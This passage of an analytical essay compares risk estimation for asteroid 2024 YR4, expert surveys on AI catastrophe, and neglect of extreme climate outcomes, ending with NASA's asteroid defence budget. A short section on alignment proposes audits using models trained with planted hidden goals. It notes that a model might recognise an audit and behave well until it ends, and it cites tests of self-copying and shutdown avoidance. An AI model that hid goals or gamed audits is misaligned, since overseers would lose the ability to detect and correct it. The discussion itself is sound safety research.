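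Further observations usually rule out an impact quickly, but this time the estimate climbed, passing 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and space agencies, issued its first formal warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave an impact probability of 1.3% and a possible blast damage range of up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, when ESA's was 2.8% and the Italian group's 2.3%. NASA's estimate fell below 1% within three days, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004%.

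More precise observations cause both the rise and the sudden fall. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations shorten the line to 100,000 kilometres, the chance rises to 13% if the Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it is not.

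The average of the possible new estimates always equals the old one, so the climb from 1.3% to 3.1% was no reason to expect a further climb. In the example, the Earth had a 42% chance of staying on the line when it first shortened, and 42% of 3.1% is 1.3%. IAWN accordingly warned in its January notice that the figure could reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%. The same rule applies to any forecast, including one about AI, so people who expect their own estimate to be higher next year should raise it now.

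### What the thresholds set in motion

By 2018, space agencies had agreed on how to respond to a possible impact by a near-Earth object (NEO). *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) lists three thresholds that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies endorsed by the United Nations, worked on with the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN).

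| Action | Chance of impact | Time to impact | Size of asteroid | Response to 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Over 1% | No limit | Over 10 m | Warning on 29 January 2025 |
| Prepare for an emergency on the ground | Over 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 m | Estimate never got that high |
| Plan space missions | Over 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 m | SMPAG met, then postponed planning |

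The 1% warning level is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Preparation on the ground starts at a higher probability because it requires a fairly narrow corridor of possible impact sites, which astronomers can't map until they know the orbit better. Mission planning starts at a lower probability and covers impacts further in the future because missions can take decades to prepare.

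On 31 January, after a threshold had been crossed, SMPAG considered the 1.3% estimate and a size range of 40–90 metres and decided that it was too early to act. It reached the same conclusion on 5 February and planned to review the case again by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than orders, and reports that NASA also thought mission planning could wait.

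Waiting was sensible because better data were about to arrive. If the estimate had still been 3% in May, the decision would have been much harder, since ground-based telescopes could not see the asteroid again until 2028, four years before the possible impact. NASA engineers found that a spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid before then, but that nobody could build one that fast.

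### Apophis and the Moon

Astronomers had faced a similar alert once before, in December 2004, when the estimated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth about 25 years later rose to 2.7%. Apophis is about 335 metres wide and has more than 170 times the volume of 2024 YR4, so nearly the same probability implied a far larger expected loss. The alert lasted only a few days. Astronomers found archived images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery, and these ruled out the impact (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

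In 2025, Micheli and his colleagues searched archives back to 1998 but found nothing usable. Images from 2016 had seemed most promising, because the asteroid should have been fairly bright that year. The team relied instead on new observations, and 63 stations eventually reported 504 of them. Borzych quotes a radar specialist who thinks that radar at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico would probably have ruled out an impact early on, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020.

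After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4, it could still have hit the Moon in 2032. By June 2025 the chance of a lunar impact was 4.3%, and most people expected to wait until 2028 for a better estimate. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) ruled out the impact using James Webb Space Telescope observations from 18 and 26 February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any telescope on the ground.

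Their figures show how much a good measurement can change a probability. Before the Webb observations, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along one axis of the 2032 encounter was -269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 23,000 kilometres. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to fall between -260,500 and -257,870 kilometres. About 4.2% of a bell curve with that centre and spread lies in this window. Webb's measurement was going to come close to settling the question whether or not it pointed to an impact. It moved the estimate to -280,610 kilometres and cut the standard deviation to 720, which left the window almost 28 standard deviations away. If it had instead put the asteroid in the middle of the window with the same precision, the chance of a lunar impact would have risen to about 93%.

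Astronomers cannot check the 3.1% or the 4.3% by counting impacts. According to the summary of a February 2025 meeting (IAWN, 2025), an asteroid of this size reaches a 1% chance of hitting the Earth about once in 50 years, so a hundred such alerts would take about 5,000 years. Astronomers trust the probabilities because the same calculations also predict where an asteroid will appear in the sky, which they can check within days. After eight months without a sighting, Webb found 2024 YR4 half a standard deviation from its predicted position.

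### Counting accidents

Accident records give rougher estimates. The disputed estimates for influenza laboratories began with four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. With so few events, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.5%, and this doesn't account for possible differences between the laboratories in question and those in the record. The range is wide but still useful to a funder, because it rules out both one escape per decade in each laboratory and one per 100,000 years, at least for an average laboratory. More years of honest reporting would narrow it.

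### Asking the experts

For AI, the best-known numbers come from Katja Grace and co-authors' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which was also the source of the 5% and 10% medians that Jones used. Respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the 1,321 answers to that wording had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

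The answers depended on the wording. A separate group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the 5% median for AI causing the outcome in any way, even though one cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined. The 5% question had no time limit and combined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can convert its answers into a yearly chance or a number of expected deaths. The respondents also answered before most of the AI systems in use today existed.

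Kestin and Soares asked almost the same question in March 2026, before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from about 50% to about 70% in roughly an hour. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands; the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had also chosen to attend, and they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The result is little evidence of what AI researchers now believe, but it shows how easily a talk can move such estimates among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

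The US-based Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions) spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Under the corrected version of Jones's model, the first figure would justify some spending and the second none, even if the whole risk fell within the next decade.

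In a later exercise the institute published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed their differences for weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much. More discussion does not seem to narrow the uncertainty the way more observations of an asteroid do. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who answer questions about AI's progress and effects, and it will be able to score many of their answers within a few years.

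### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, to find the beliefs behind risk estimates. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about AI safety concepts. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

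Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with one central concept correlated at -0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their concern could explain their familiarity. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their views hardly changed. The survey's response rate was about 10%, and the sample included only around ten safety researchers.

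Some of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and often hears others say 50% could consistently hold both views.

### Whose numbers deserve weight

One way to choose between experts is to look at their past forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the Olympiad more than a decade earlier than other forecasters had predicted in 2021.

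These misses are a good reason to distrust a low estimate of catastrophe that assumes slow progress, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the estimate. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 40% chance that AI would surpass people this century and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of extinction, close to the superforecasters' median. If the 40% should have been 100%, the estimate rises to 1%, still only a third of the experts' figure. The remaining gap depends on what happens once such systems exist, which mathematics competitions don't test.

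Forecasting errors on different questions are also correlated. If AI improves faster than people expected, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so dozens of bad forecasts may stem from one mistake. And a good record of forecasting AI progress does not make someone a neutral judge of its dangers. The leaders of AI companies may know better than most how fast their systems are improving, but they have a financial interest in people believing both that AI will be powerful and that their companies can control it.

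Still, the record is a reason to give AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on questions about how soon a capability will arrive. Neither group has a record of predicting whether that capability will lead to disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over applies to both.

### The mean or the median

Anyone who uses expert estimates anyway must still combine them. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, both matching the 2023 survey. Without the 63% estimate, the mean would be 4.5%.

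The choice between the median and the mean estimate matters a great deal when effort is allocated in proportion to expected loss. If a funder divides its money this way between AI and an equally harmful threat with a 5% chance of occurring, AI gets half the budget using the median (5%) and 76% using the mean (16.2%). In the corrected version of Jones's model, moving from 5% to 16.2% raises optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to roughly 21%.

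For a funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because expected loss is an average over the possibilities. But the mean gives a careless or confused answer as much weight as a considered one, and a few people who type 90% can raise it substantially. The median is less sensitive to such answers, but it ignores how worried the most worried people are. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 6.8% for the five experts. None of these methods adds evidence. In February 2025 the three estimates for 2024 YR4 had a mean of 2.7% and a median of 2.8%, so the choice between them made little difference.

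One of the five experts accounts for more than three-quarters of their mean estimate. A funder who uses the mean is mostly acting on the possibility that this expert is right, so it would be worth spending a good deal to find out whether that is the case.

### What could settle the question for alignment

Webb could settle the lunar question because the asteroid would appear in measurably different places in the sky depending on whether it was going to hit or miss the Moon. An equivalent test for alignment would need a question on which worried and sceptical experts predict different results, and both groups would have to say beforehand how much the result would change their estimates. The 2024 exercise looked for such questions, and one of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering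 it would probably close only a small part of the gap between the two groups, since a system may be able to do these things without ever trying to.

A test of what systems try to do would be more informative. Researchers could train harmful hidden goals into some models, mix them with ordinary models, and ask a separate team to identify them. This would measure how often an audit detects such goals. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of having a harmful hidden goal, and an audit catches 90% of such models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that passed would then have about a 0.6% chance of having a harmful goal, and a flagged model would have a 49% chance. If the audit caught only half of the harmful models, a model that passed would still have a 2.7% chance, so the result would do little to settle the argument.

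To show that auditors miss fewer than one fault in ten, researchers would need to plant about 30 faults and the auditors would need to find them all. The same statistical rule applies to years without an accident. The study would cost little compared with the budgets Jones discusses, but it would be worth paying for only if a developer or regulator were prepared to act on the result, for instance by withholding a model that failed.

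An audit would be less conclusive than Webb's images for two reasons. Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves in training. A capable model might also recognise the audit and behave well until it is over. Auditors can partly deal with the second problem by examining the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and by including planted models that researchers have trained to hide their goals. Astronomers could rule out an impact by 2024 YR4 for the next hundred years, but an audit covers one model, and developers replace their models every few months, so auditors would have to keep repeating the work.

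## Whether climate science neglects its own worst cases

A second disagreement is about what scientists study when nobody directs them. On Polanyi's account, a large, well-funded field should examine its own worst cases, because some of its members will see an opportunity there. Currie's argument about incentives suggests that most will avoid them. Climate science is a good test case. Its researchers publish about 50,000 relevant studies a year, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses them. They have also known since the 1970s that warming could turn out much worse than their central estimate.

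### Why the range has a long upper end

Much of the uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, which is how far the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. The concentration was 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation and about 416 ppm in 2020. In Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), scientists who had just finished a four-year assessment of climate sensitivity expected the carbon dioxide concentration to reach 560 ppm, double the pre-industrial level, around 2060 unless emissions fell.

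In its simplest form, the calculation is

sensitivity = F/λ

Here F is the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, and λ is the additional heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The best estimates in IPCC (2021) are about 3.9 watts per square metre for F and 1.3 for λ, which gives a sensitivity of 3.0°C. If the true value of λ is 1.7, sensitivity is 2.3°C, but if it is 0.9, sensitivity is 4.4°C. Both values differ from the best estimate of λ by 0.4, but the lower one changes sensitivity by almost twice as much. Clouds are the main reason λ is uncertain, since they can either cool or warm the planet and nobody knows exactly how they will change.

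High values of climate sensitivity are also hard to rule out by observation. Air pollution has cooled the planet by an uncertain amount, so sensitivity could be high even though warming so far has been modest. The best single piece of evidence against high values comes from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The Earth was then 3–7°C colder than today, and a very sensitive planet should have cooled more.

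Part of the long tail in older estimates came from the statistical methods. Bayesian estimates start with an assumption about which values are plausible and update it with data. Treating every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally likely means assuming a 75% chance of more than 5°C before looking at any evidence. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* calls this approach "fundamentally unsound" and finds that with a plausible starting assumption, or fuller use of the data, the upper 95% limit falls to around 4°C. The IPCC later put that limit at 5°C, so better statistics shortened the tail but did not remove it.

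### Checking the 18% figure

People who think the field neglects its worst cases often say there is an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this figure to the IPCC's 2021 report, and the University of Cambridge's press release for the paper repeats it. But the figure does not appear in the section of the report that combines the evidence. The IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C, and said it could not rule out values above 5°C.

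The figure probably comes from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, in which Sherwood, Webb and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 6–18%, depending on the assumptions, so 18% is the top of their range. The IPCC's ranges imply a lower chance. If values outside each range are equally likely to fall above it or below it, there is a 17% chance of more than 4°C and a 5% chance of more than 5°C. A lognormal distribution with a median of 3°C, fitted to those points, gives about a 9% chance of more than 4.5°C.

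Both 9% and 18% are mid-range probabilities, so the mistake doesn't change what kind of risk this is, but it does double the expected loss from the tail.

Climate scientists have not neglected the probability of high climate sensitivity. The IPCC weighed four separate kinds of evidence about sensitivity, and researchers keep refining the estimate. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, for instance, repeats the calculation with a new measurement of one cloud effect. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would save $10 trillion if policy responded perfectly. Whether anyone has studied what would happen if sensitivity were high is a separate question.

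### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to measure whether climate science neglects its worst cases. They used a program to count every temperature written as a number followed by °C in the IPCC's main reports of 2013 and 2014 and its special reports up to 2020. They then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability at carbon dioxide concentrations of 550 and 700 ppm, using probabilities from *Climate Shock* (2015), a book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. Stated policies at the time were leading to roughly 550 ppm, and many scenarios without strong climate policy passed 700 ppm by 2100.

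More than half of the temperature mentions were of 1.5°C. At 700 ppm of carbon dioxide, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of mentions, and warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability but accounted for under 1%. The IPCC had published a special report on 1.5°C in 2018, at governments' request. Excluding it narrowed the gap between mentions and probabilities but did not close it. The distribution of mentions matched the distribution of probabilities only if carbon dioxide stopped at about 450 ppm, or 550 ppm with the special report excluded.

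A year later, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to every IPCC report up to April 2022, about 11,000 mentions in all. The first four assessments, published from 1990 to 2007, mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. The fifth shifted towards 2°C, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2°C, while 49% were of 1.5°C. Forecasts at the time put warming by 2100 at 2.1–3.9°C.

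The program could not separate changes in the global average from other temperatures. In the impacts report of 2014, "8°C" appears three times. One mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature at which salmon do best. For the second study, the researchers read a sample of 60 mentions of each temperature and found that 70–90% of mentions up to 4°C were about a change in the global average, compared with 10–40% of those above 4°C. Counting the irrelevant mentions makes the gap look smaller than it is.

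A more serious problem is that the 2021 comparison mixes time scales. At 700 ppm, carbon dioxide is two and a half times its pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings, which would lead to 5.9°C of warming at a sensitivity of 4.5°C. So the 10% chance of 6°C is nearly the same as the 9% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. Both describe warming once the oceans have fully warmed, which can take thousands of years. For shorter periods, the IPCC estimates the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year. This is very likely to be 1.2–2.4°C, with a best estimate of 1.8°C. Scaled up to 700 ppm, the best estimate is 2.4°C, and there is only about a 5% chance of more than 3.2°C.

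Other greenhouse gases would add to that, but authors writing about this century have much less reason to discuss 6°C than the 10% figure suggests. The gap around 3°C is harder to explain, because that much warming by 2100 was well inside the forecast range and, by one 2017 estimate, more likely than not.

Mentions are also a poor measure of research effort, because one study can mention a temperature fifty times. The IPCC does no research of its own, and the subjects of its special reports reflect what governments ask for. Jehn and his colleagues also searched Web of Science and Google Scholar and found a similar distribution, but the searches returned too many irrelevant results for them to give firm numbers.

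### A call for research on catastrophe

Building on these findings, *Climate Endgame* proposed research on four subjects: how a much hotter planet would behave over the long term, how warming could kill very large numbers of people, how fragile societies are, and how to combine all this with other global dangers in a single assessment. Kemp and his ten co-authors defined extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100. They asked for a special report on catastrophic climate change from the IPCC, which had published 14 special reports but none on extreme warming.

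Their best evidence of neglect comes from a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, not from counting temperatures. Only 189 of the papers, or 9%, included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, conflict and migration. The IPCC itself had noted that few studies estimate the total damage from warming above 3°C.

They are especially concerned about cascades, in which one failure causes the next. One study they cite covered the four regions that grow most of the world's maize. It estimated that the chance of harvests in all four falling by more than 10% in the same year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Agricultural scientists can make that estimate with existing methods. It takes a different kind of research to work out whether the resulting food prices would bring down governments, and whether neighbouring countries would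 close their borders or stop exporting grain.

In a reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate research already leans heavily on extreme scenarios. Kemp and his colleagues answered in a letter whose title called catastrophic risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". The phrase "safe to study" addressed a worry that talk of catastrophe makes people give up. *Climate Endgame* describes the evidence on hopeful and frightening messages as mixed, and mixed evidence seems a weak reason to leave a risk unstudied.

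### Extreme emissions and extreme warming

The critics' main example is RCP8.5, the highest emissions pathway the IPCC has used, later renamed SSP5-8.5. It leads to about 4.3°C of warming by 2100. Falling renewable energy prices and new climate policies have made such high emissions unlikely, yet a great many impact studies rely on it. Pielke, in *A Rapidly Closing Window to Secure a Liveable Future*, complains that the pathway is "infused throughout" the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts, and that the report often ignores or plays down people's ability to adapt.

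In an online discussion of the second counting study, a reader made the same objection to its headline claim, saying that almost every graph in the latest report included RCP8.5, so researchers were studying warming of about 4°C all the time. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, much less than mentions of temperatures had shifted. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a paper on flooding under RCP8.5 may never mention 4.3°C, and a program that searches for temperatures would then miss it.

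Both sides can be right, because the same emissions pathway can lead to different levels of warming. The table shows the eventual warming for three concentrations of carbon dioxide and three values of climate sensitivity.

| Carbon dioxide | Sensitivity of 2°C | Sensitivity of 3°C | Sensitivity of 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ppm | 1.9°C | 2.9°C | 4.4°C |
| 700 ppm | 2.6°C | 4.0°C | 5.9°C |
| 900 ppm | 3.4°C | 5.1°C | 7.6°C |

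A study that combines very high emissions with average sensitivity belongs in the middle of the bottom row. If governments keep emissions down, the bottom row becomes irrelevant, but the right-hand column still matters. At 550 ppm, warming of 4.4°C is possible, which is more than average sensitivity would produce at 700 ppm. Full climate models show the same overlap. *Climate Endgame* reports that the hottest quarter of results for a medium-high emissions pathway is well above the coolest quarter for RCP8.5's successor.

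Impact researchers may have spent too much effort on improbable emissions and too little on the chance that probable emissions will cause more warming than expected. Many of them studied a hot world without studying its worst consequences. A paper that estimates wheat yields under RCP8.5, for example, does not cover wars or financial crises. Some studies also made the future too bleak by pairing RCP8.5 with a poor world and slow economic growth, even though such a world would be unlikely to burn so much fuel. More studies like these would not fill the gap Kemp and his colleagues describe.

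Impact studies based on RCP8.5 are still useful for estimating what 4°C of warming would do, even if the scenario's emissions are implausible. They mislead readers who take the scenario as a forecast.

### Why researchers look at lower temperatures

The simplest explanation is that scientists answered the question governments asked. Countries adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C in 2010 and added the aspiration of 1.5°C in Paris in 2015. The assessments shifted after each target was set, the fifth (published in 2013 and 2014) towards 2°C and the sixth towards 1.5°C. Jehn and his colleagues also tested some rival explanations. Estimates of climate sensitivity had narrowed at both ends, which gives no reason to favour low temperatures, and a count of the years mentioned in the reports showed no recent shift to nearer dates.

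Studying the targets was sensible, because a government choosing between 1.5°C and 2°C needs to know how much damage the extra half degree would do. But governments also have to decide how much to spend on avoiding warming above their target, and research on the targets helps little with that decision.

Extreme warming is also harder to study. Climate models often leave out processes that could speed up warming, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost, and no modern society has lived through 4°C of warming. A paper on crop yields at 2°C is easier for a young researcher to finish than one on the collapse of trade at 5°C, and easier for reviewers to judge.

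The third explanation is caution. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues proposed in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists lean towards less alarming conclusions because they value restraint and demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out the possible acceleration of ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica because researchers could not yet model it well. Readers who took the headline range as complete would have underestimated the risk.

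Outside pressure may strengthen this habit. Tim Lenton, a co-author of *Climate Endgame*, told Inside Climate News (*Scientists Say It's 'Fatally Foolish' To Not Study Catastrophic Climate Outcomes*) that the IPCC had shied away from extreme impacts partly because sceptics funded by the oil industry kept attacking it. He added that the IPCC's consensus process is partly political, which affects what stays in the drafts. International AI assessments modelled on the IPCC could face the same pressure.

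Scientists' caution probably explains less of the shift than the policy targets do, since scientists were presumably just as cautious in the 1990s, when the IPCC's coverage was balanced. Caution could still explain why coverage of the very highest temperatures was thin throughout. The IPCC has also acknowledged the tail risks, stating in a headline statement of its 2021 report that low-likelihood outcomes, such as the collapse of ice sheets, "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment".

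### How much a fat tail should count

Whether this neglect matters depends on how much of the expected loss is in the tail. Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the tail could outweigh everything else. Suppose damage of size D cuts consumption to e^(-D) of its normal level. With relative risk aversion a, the parameter that drove Growiec and Prettner's results, an extra dollar is then worth e^(aD) times as much as it would be without the damage. The expected value of a dollar saved for that future is the sum, over every possible D, of

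p(D) × e^(aD)

where p(D) is the probability density of D. If p(D) has a thin tail, like a bell curve, it falls faster than e^(aD) rises and the total is finite. In a fat tail, p(D) falls only as fast as a power of D, such as 1/D^4. The exponential then wins in the end, and the total is infinite for any positive a. Taken literally, people today should give up almost everything to have slightly more in the worst futures.

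Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. The formula F/λ can also produce a fat tail if λ might be arbitrarily close to zero. Weitzman did not recommend infinite spending. Setting a limit on how bad things can get makes the total finite, but its size then depends heavily on the limit, and there is little data to help choose it.

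William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If people valued money that way, they would pay almost any amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and in practice they don't. Nordhaus also found that catastrophe in his model required high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure to act, all together. Governments that learn sensitivity is high can cut emissions faster, but the theorem does not account for this response.

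Nordhaus is right that the infinity should not guide a budget, but the tail can matter a great deal without it. The smooth curve fitted to the IPCC's ranges has no fat tail in Weitzman's sense and gives a 9% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. If damage rises with the square of warming, roughly as in Nordhaus's model, that 9% accounts for about 24% of the expected damage. If damage rises with the fourth power, it accounts for 46%, and with the sixth power, 70%. *When tails wag the decision* (2017) makes the related point that including the uncertain tails of climate sensitivity can be crucial to a decision.

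Nobody knows how steeply economic damage rises with temperature, because so few studies estimate damage above 3°C. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a curve on which 6°C of warming would halve the world's output, while Nordhaus's implied a loss of less than a tenth. Models that include tipping points, where a part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, disagree almost as much. *Climate Endgame* cites one in which tipping points have a 10% chance of doubling the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and another in which they raise the best carbon price eightfold. Research that narrowed these differences could change how fast governments ought to cut emissions, so its value of information is high, and probably higher than that of another study comparing 1.5°C with 2°C.

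### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The best-known tipping point is a possible shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north, return cold water at depth and help keep northern Europe mild. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Jonathan Baker and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 climate models with very high greenhouse gas levels or large inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept some of it going.

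Later that year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at simulations that ran beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak remnant can count as either survival or shutdown, and few models have run so far into the future. The 25% is a share of model runs, which may share faults, so it should not be read as the probability of a shutdown. Even so, a serious harm that appears in a quarter of low-emission runs deserves more study.

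Public funders have begun to support research on extreme climate risks. In February 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research, announced £81 million over five years for forecasting tipping points. It asked teams to build an early-warning system for two it had chosen in advance, the Greenland ice sheet and the circulation of the northern North Atlantic. The programme will produce new measurements as well as models, which should help with the most basic difficulty in studying extremes.

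The next IPCC assessment will also give more space to unlikely but severe outcomes. In February 2025 governments agreed on outlines for its three main reports, and the outline for the physical science report includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. Governments did not adopt the proposal for a special report on catastrophic change. The only special report planned for this cycle is on cities, due in March 2027, and the final synthesis is due by late 2029. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC, but the IPCC said that work on the reports would continue.

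Climate modellers have designed new emissions scenarios for that assessment and excluded emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 as implausible. After press coverage of the change in May 2026, the IPCC had to explain that it neither wrote nor owned the scenarios. Lowering the top of the range will make the next impact studies more realistic. It could also leave very high warming even less studied, unless researchers run the new scenarios with high as well as average values for climate sensitivity.

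## What turned asteroid detection into funded work

The third disagreement is about why a field's priorities change. If good arguments are enough, people who worry about a neglected risk should publish better arguments and wait. Asteroids are a useful test because the case for looking for them has changed little since the early 1990s, while NASA's yearly spending on asteroid defence grew about eightyfold between 2009 and 2024.

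### From a layer of clay to an act of Congress

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had struck the Earth and filled the air with dust. About a decade later, researchers identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, which persuaded many doubters.

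The hypothesis made impacts a serious scientific subject, but NASA had no sustained programme to look for asteroids until 1998. Congress acted mainly in response to astronomical events. In 1989 astronomers noticed the asteroid Asclepius only after it had passed close to the Earth, and the following year Congress told NASA to study how to find such objects. The Spaceguard report of 1992 proposed an international network of telescopes. In July 1994 pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Congress pressed NASA for a survey, and in 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre wide within ten years. It spent $3–5 million a year on the search and reached the goal by about 2011.

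The next target came from a cost-benefit study. In 2003 a team working for NASA estimated that there were about 1,100 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, and that one hits the Earth about every half a million years. The team also estimated that about half a million objects were large enough to get through the atmosphere (at least 50–100 metres wide), and that one of these hits about every thousand years. SpaceRef's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* (2003) quotes the team's recommendation of a catalogue that is 90% complete for hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. Congress put the study's target into law in 2005, a year after the alarm over Apophis, and gave NASA until 2020 to meet it.

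### Where the money came from

The law provided no money. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on asteroid searches, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), Casey Dreier tries to explain why this changed. Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration. The table combines his figures with those for 2024 and 2028 from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

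| Fiscal year | NASA spending on asteroid defence | What NASA was planning or building |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches with existing telescopes |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A visit by astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid |
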